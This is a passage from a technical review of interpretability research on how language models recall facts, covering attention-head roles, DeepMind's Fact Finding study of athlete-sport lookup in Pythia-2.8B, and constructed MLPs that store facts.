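- Relation heads promote many possible answers to the question, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers also promote many answers that fit the relation.

Suppose the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in. Subject heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 2 each to "Italy" and "Spain". Each group alone leaves a tie, but together they give "Italy" 4 points and the others 2. If these were the only three words, "Italy" would have a probability of

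e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e²) ≈ 79%

The scores are invented, but the example shows how a model can answer correctly without any single head combining subject and relation. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. They called a head a subject or relation head if one source contributed more than ten times as much as the other, so the boundaries between the types depend partly on that threshold.

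Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) also found parallel contributions in newer models, in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They studied facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the year affected the answer by two routes. Information from the year reached the subject's tokens in early-to-middle layers and shifted the subject's vector towards the right club. The final token also attended to the year directly, and MLP layers there turned this information into a preference for one answer.

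When Niwa and colleagues opened one route at a time, the sum of the separate effects was within 5% of the joint effect in three models and within 7% in the fourth. The subject route supplied 64–75% of the combined effect for relations involving political offices, but only 20–46% for those involving sports teams.

Selective extraction still occurred. Niwa and colleagues picked out the heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation. Removing what these heads took from the last subject token changed 52–67% of the correct answers, compared with 8–12% for random heads that contributed a similar amount. All the prompts put the year before the subject; if the year had come after, the subject's tokens could not have used it.

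### Does the relation always arrive first?

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the order of the steps in four models by copying the final token's vector from one prompt into another. If the first prompt asks for the language of France and the second for its capital, a successful transfer of the relation changes "Paris" to "French". If the first asks for the capital of Japan, a successful transfer of the subject changes "Paris" to "Tokyo". In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, relation transfers began to work reliably at layer 10 and subject transfers at layer 20. The gap between the two was 10 to 16 layers across the four models.

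The subject's information was available much earlier at its own token, where copying the vector worked 90–100% of the time in early layers. This supports the idea that moving the information causes the delay. But the tests also included tasks such as forming plurals and past tenses, so the order may be a general feature of how these models fill in blanks rather than specific to facts.

The pattern Geva et al. found doesn't hold for every kind of language model. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) adapted attention knockout to Mamba models, which pass information along in a running state instead of ordinary attention. On 672 facts, information again moved directly from the subject to the final token in the later-middle layers. But the relation mattered mainly in later layers, while in GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, which are transformers,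 it mattered early.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the relation from what each attention head adds just before the model writes the object. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, the probes were right about 90–91% of the time in four Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes received only what the heads had taken from the last subject token. Much of the signal therefore came from the rest of the prompt, as the second step would predict.

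Results varied widely across 16 relations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for the constellation a star belongs to but only 40% for the vague relation "part of". A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

### Attention in Qwen, and more than one path

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts for each. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers mattered most at the last subject token. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention outputs after adding noise had a large effect, and removing those outputs sharply reduced the number of subject-related words. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models rely more on attention to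 recall facts.

Another test by Choe and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They restored the subject's vector but kept one component corrupted, to measure how much of the recovery depended on that component. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, corrupting the most influential attention layer removed only 8.25% of the recovery, while corrupting the corresponding MLP layer removed 83.55%. They suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

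Alternatively, early attention may assemble the name, and MLP layers may then supply the facts. Removing attention would then keep the name's last token from receiving information about the rest of the name, so recall would suffer even if attention stored no facts. The evidence that Qwen differs is therefore stronger than the evidence that its attention layers store the facts. Results also varied within families. In the removal test, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, but LLaMA-3.1-8B did not.

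In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked more closely at the enrichment step in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each model. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the subject's vectors after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, LLaMA needed no further processing of the subject after about layer 5, and Qwen needed none after about layer 8.

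They then replaced the subject's vectors with those for Bill Gates at some layers, to find which layers the subject could skip. The shortest working paths they found still used several layers, but 33.1% of those in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen skipped at least one. When the search could also use later layers, it found a different working path for 80.1% of the LLaMA prompts and 82.7% of the Qwen prompts. These paths were longer and ended much deeper in the network.

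Enrichment and extraction also overlap more than the three-step description implies. In 44.5% of LLaMA cases, the finished subject vector was not enough to produce the right answer when earlier layers held information about the wrong person. The model must have been using information that moved out of the subject's tokens before that vector was finished.

Hochman and colleagues propose that this explains why edits can succeed away from the traced location, because an edit may work by changing any stage that the subject's vector has to pass through. They did not test this by editing weights. It is also unclear whether a model uses the alternative paths when nobody interferes with it, or they are leftovers from training.

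## DeepMind's attempt to explain recall neuron by neuron

Geva et al. showed that early MLP layers fill the vector at the last subject token with information about the subject, but they did not show how the weights in those layers turn a name into facts. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain this down to individual neurons for one small set of facts. They published the project, *Fact Finding*, as five posts in December 2023. They isolated the layers that do the lookup but mostly failed to explain how those layers work.

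A neuron is one entry in an MLP layer's hidden vector. A model can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them, which researchers call superposition. A single neuron then means little on its own, so the layer is harder to interpret than if each neuron detected one athlete. The team expected to find superposition in factual recall because there is always another fact to learn, and facts about different people rarely interfere with each other. A model never has to look up Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth at the same token, so the two can share neurons.

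### Reducing recall to five MLP layers

Google DeepMind studied how Pythia-2.8B, a model with 32 layers, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The model read prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by one example about golf. According to Google DeepMind's second post, the team started with several thousand athletes and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Selecting athletes by whether the model answers correctly can let in lucky guesses. If the model picked one of the three sports at random for 1,000 athletes it didn't know, about 333 of the answers would be right. The team set the threshold at 50% to exclude most of these guesses.

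To find the components that matter, the researchers replaced one component's output with its output for an athlete in another sport, but only along the direct path from that component to the model's answer. Only a few attention heads had much effect, and they mostly attended to the last token of the name. Further tests led to a simplified circuit, which refines the three steps of Geva et al.:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the name's tokens together at the last one. For a two-token name, the result is roughly a first-name vector plus a last-name vector.
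2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport.
3. Attention heads in middle and later layers carry the sport to the final token of the prompt.

The most important head was L16H20, which is head 20 in layer 16. It raises the score of the right sport directly, and several other heads also read its output. The team used its weights to make a probe:

score(sport) = u · (W h)

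Here h is the residual stream vector at the last name token, W is the matrix the head applies to it, and u is the vector the model uses to score the word for that sport. The probe picks the sport with the highest score. Because its weights come from the model, it needs no training data and is harder to overfit than a trained probe.

Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe kept 98% accuracy; the full model scores 100% because of how the athletes were selected. Reading the sport after layer 6 instead gave about 90%. Removing attention after the first two layers also reduced accuracy only slightly, as did removing all the text before the name. With the lookup simplified too, accuracy was 85% at layer 6 and reached 94% when more MLP layers were included. Layer 6 is therefore a convenient cutoff rather than a natural boundary, and the team says that almost any layer from 4 to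 15 would have worked.

The team still had to explain five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total. That is more than 30 neurons per athlete, so many different explanations could fit the data. Pythia can probably recall more than 50,000 facts, but the team tested only these 1,500.

### Neurons as name detectors

A single neuron can detect a full name. Suppose its inputs are 1 when the first name is Michael and 1 when the last name is Jordan, and it computes

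max(0, is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith, Keith Jordan and everyone else. A model with one such neuron per person would not be using superposition, so the team considered a version in which each neuron detects many names and each name activates its own combination of neurons. They call this hypothesis single-step detokenization. Under it, every neuron reads the name tokens directly and adds all the known facts about the person.

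Google DeepMind's third post describes three tests of this idea. If the neurons all read the name tokens directly, the five layers should work without one another's outputs. But performance dropped when the team cut the connections between them, especially those from layer 2. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea, because layer 2 might only change the tokens in a fixed way that later layers depend on, such as doubling the last name.

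The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, including his college, his shirt number and his film *Space Jam*. They set each neuron to its average value and measured the effect on each answer. A neuron's effect on one fact did little to predict its effect on another, except for two facts whose answers are years. The test covered only one athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one is disabled, but the result is hard to reconcile with neurons that add all the facts at once.

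The third test asked whether the neurons that feed L16H20 detect the full name themselves. The team measured this with what they call the non-linear excess. Let A mean that the first name is Michael and B that the last name is Jordan, and let E be a neuron's average activation:

excess = E(A and B) − E(A only) − E(B only) + E(neither)

The excess is positive if the neuron responds to the combination more than its responses to the separate names would predict:

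| Neuron computes | Michael Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Jordan | Keith Smith | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A plus B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A neuron could have a positive excess just because its input already combines the names. The team therefore calculated how much of the excess came from the neuron's own non-linear function. The median share was about 23%, so most of the combining had usually happened in earlier layers. The calculation involved many subjective choices, and some of these neurons may only amplify the signal for a sport that earlier neurons produced. But amplification is also an intermediate step, and single-step lookup has none.

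### The Michael Duncan problem

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but this doesn't mean that someone called Michael Duncan does. A code that adds first and last names has trouble with this. Suppose a basketball neuron gives each name token a score and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. Whatever the scores are,

Michael Jordan + Tim Duncan = Michael Duncan + Tim Jordan

because both sides contain the same four tokens. If both players are above the threshold, at least one of the other two names must be as well.

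Under the hash and lookup hypothesis, the model solves this in two stages. Early MLP layers hash each name, scrambling it into a vector nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, even names that share a token. Later lookup layers can then respond to a chosen set of these vectors, such as those of all the basketball players. A layer with random weights should already scramble names fairly well, so the facts would be in the lookup layers.

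The strong form of the hypothesis predicts that scrambled vectors contain no information about the sport and that the model processes known and unknown names alike. Neither prediction held. When the team trained linear probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest, accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown combinations of first and last names, even in layer 1.

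The team found some evidence for scrambling. They measured how far each layer's output departed from the equation above, on a scale where 100% means the additive structure has disappeared. Most MLP outputs scored 60–70%. The residual stream, which still contains the original sum, rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. Layers with random weights broke the structure less, so training had increased the effect.

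This leaves a weaker hypothesis, that early layers mostly scramble names but also add some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. It fits the results, but it would also fit many other results, since it includes no estimate of how much scrambling or information to expect.

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 shows how difficult it is to go further. It activates more for baseball players than for other athletes, and used alone as a test for baseball it has an AUROC of 0.89. Setting its activation to its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, equivalent to the probability of the right answer falling from about 85% to 75%. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already present, but its AUROC was still 0.83 after the researchers removed the directions that carry this signal from its input weights.

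To test whether the neuron was looking up individual players, the team kept only the part of each athlete's vector that was perpendicular to the vectors of all the other athletes. The neuron still did better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.60, which at first looked like evidence of lookup. The team later realized that, because the vectors are noisy, this method may not remove all of a shared baseball signal. The neuron also activates outside baseball, on "External" in "External links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

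### Is there anything to find in a lookup table?

In its fourth post, Google DeepMind argues that the failure was to be expected. In pure memorization, learned examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't reveal which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

The argument distinguishes features that many examples share, such as "the first name is George", from features of a single example, such as "this is Michael Jordan". The post calls them macrofeatures and microfeatures. If a macrofeature of the name helped to predict the sport, the model could generalize from it, and the task would not be pure memorization. The intermediate steps of a pure lookup can therefore contain only macrofeatures that don't help and mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might, for example, compute

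3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

with one term for every athlete. This describes the neuron exactly on the athletes in the list, but it is just a table of its activations. The same description would work for a neuron in an image classifier, where there may also be a shorter one, such as "detects a vertical edge on the left". In pure memorization, according to the post, no shorter description in terms of meaningful features exists.

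The argument is convincing for a pure lookup, but recalling an athlete's sport is not entirely a lookup. The last token of a name predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess, and the name's cultural origin may also help. The post calls such tasks "memorization with rules of thumb" and compares them to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorized. Meaningful features could exist for the part that follows rules.

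The argument also doesn't rule out a simple method with meaningless intermediate steps. For example, the layers could hash a name and then look up the result. Nobody could interpret the hashed name, but the two stages would still explain how the layers work. The post accepts that such explanations are possible, and suggests that a network might resemble a vote among many weak, independent classifiers. But there are endless hypotheses of this kind, and each one that fails has close variants that are harder to test.

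As a cleaner test, the team trained networks of one or two MLP layers to memorize random labels for pairs of integers, but found them no easier to interpret than Pythia. They left these experiments out of the post because the results were all negative, so readers cannot judge how thorough the search was.

### Treating early layers as an embedding table

Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers stop asking how early layers look up facts and study the result instead. A model reads each token's initial vector from a table, and nobody tries to explain how the table works. Researchers could likewise treat the early layers as a table with an entry for "Michael Jordan" that contains directions for his sport, his team and so on. The team calls these entries multi-token embeddings. The main support for this view is that the model looks up an athlete's sport from the name alone, whatever text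 precedes it. The team studied only athletes and warns that questions that combine several facts may work differently.

If early layers mainly assemble names and words, they should depend mostly on nearby text. Google DeepMind's fifth post tested this on ordinary text by removing all but the last few tokens and comparing the resulting vectors with the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Similarity was high in early layers and fell gradually up to about layer 10, so early layers do specialize in nearby text. But they also use some information from further back, since similarity was often below 0.95 even after layer 0. Punctuation and common words such as "and" depended most on distant text, perhaps because the model doesn't have to assemble them from several tokens first.

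### Giving up

The team essentially gave up after the equivalent of six to seven months of full-time work by one person. They came to suspect that the lookup may be fundamentally uninterpretable, but said they were far from ruling out an explanation. They also took the failure as evidence against the goal of explaining a whole model in full detail. They still thought interpretability could be useful if researchers explained the important parts and left others, such as this lookup, as black boxes.

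In a comment on the first post, the researcher Lawrence Chan agreed that memorization is a reason for pessimism. Models can repeat random strings from their training data, and such strings may have no internal structure. Chan hoped that researchers could understand dangerous capabilities by studying the circuits that use facts, even if nobody can explain how the model produces those facts.

Nanda reviewed the project around the end of 2024 and called the results "fairly negative". He still considered the circuit analysis one of the studies of factual recall he trusted most, though he admitted he was biased. He thought the project had taken too long and that few people had built on it. AutoCircuit, a software library for finding circuits, reuses the athlete circuit as an example.

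Nanda's review recommended other approaches, such as transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a wider approximation in which few units are active at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a related method to trace simple behaviours in an 18-layer model. These methods make it easier to see which features a layer reads and writes, but they leave the original neurons unexplained.

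### Building a layer that stores facts

In late 2025, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, tried the reverse approach. Instead of taking apart a trained MLP, they calculated weights that would make one store a chosen set of facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, then gave a simpler recipe. With k and v for a fact's key and value, the layer's output for an input z is

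Σ v · K(k, z)

where the sum runs over all the facts and K measures how similar the input is to each key. The layer's first two matrices are random, and a formula gives the last one, so the basic version needs no training. K is approximately the square of the ordinary similarity k · z. Squaring matters because it shrinks small overlaps: for vectors of length 1, an overlap of 0.1 with the wrong key becomes 0.01, while the match with the right key stays at 1.

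The same trick would solve the Michael Duncan problem. Suppose the four name tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a basketball neuron adds up a name's similarity to "Michael Jordan" and to "Tim Duncan":

| Name | Ordinary similarity | Squared similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
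| Tim Jordan | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

With squared similarity, a threshold of 3 separates the two players from the other names. The hidden vector in such a layer is made of products of random projections, so a person could not interpret it, but the method as a whole is easy to explain. This supports the fourth post's claim about intermediate steps, but it also shows that a lookup can be understood without them.

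Garcia and colleagues proved that the layer can store F facts with a number of weights proportional to F log F when the keys and values are spread evenly in all directions. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because choosing each fact's answer from F possibilities takes log F bits. Earlier studies had found that trained language models also store facts at about this rate.

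The construction matches the rate, but trained models don't necessarily use the same method. Its best version still needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained on the same facts, so training finds something more efficient. Garcia and colleagues also showed that, under a technical condition, any MLP can be rewritten as a sum of stored values weighted by similarity, whether or not it has memorized anything. Like the table of a neuron's activations, this description is exact but doesn't explain how a particular trained layer works.

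The transformers used in these tests also differed greatly from ordinary models. Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and fix some of the attention weights, because otherwise the transformer could bypass the MLP or store the facts elsewhere. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to use a separate fact-storing MLP, and could then edit facts by swapping in a new MLP. When they changed 10% of the facts this way, the editing score was 0.999, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit. They leave pretrained models to future work.

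Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, described a model whose MLP stores no facts. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations, and let the subjects' initial vectors change during training. Each subject's vector came to contain a sum of its attributes, and the MLP learned to select the one that matched the relation in the question. To check this, they froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded new facts. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without retraining.

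In larger pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues have only correlational evidence. They trained linear probes to predict the object from the vector at the last subject token. On Wikipedia facts that three Llama and Qwen models could recall, the probes ranked the right word first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the network.

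This is compatible with the multi-token embeddings of *Fact Finding*, since in both accounts the subject's vector holds many attributes for later components to select from. But in the one-layer transformers each subject was a single token, so training could store the facts directly in its initial vector. "Michael Jordan" is two tokens and has no initial vector of its own, so a pretrained model has to compute a vector for the full name from those tokens. The DeepMind team could not explain how it does this.
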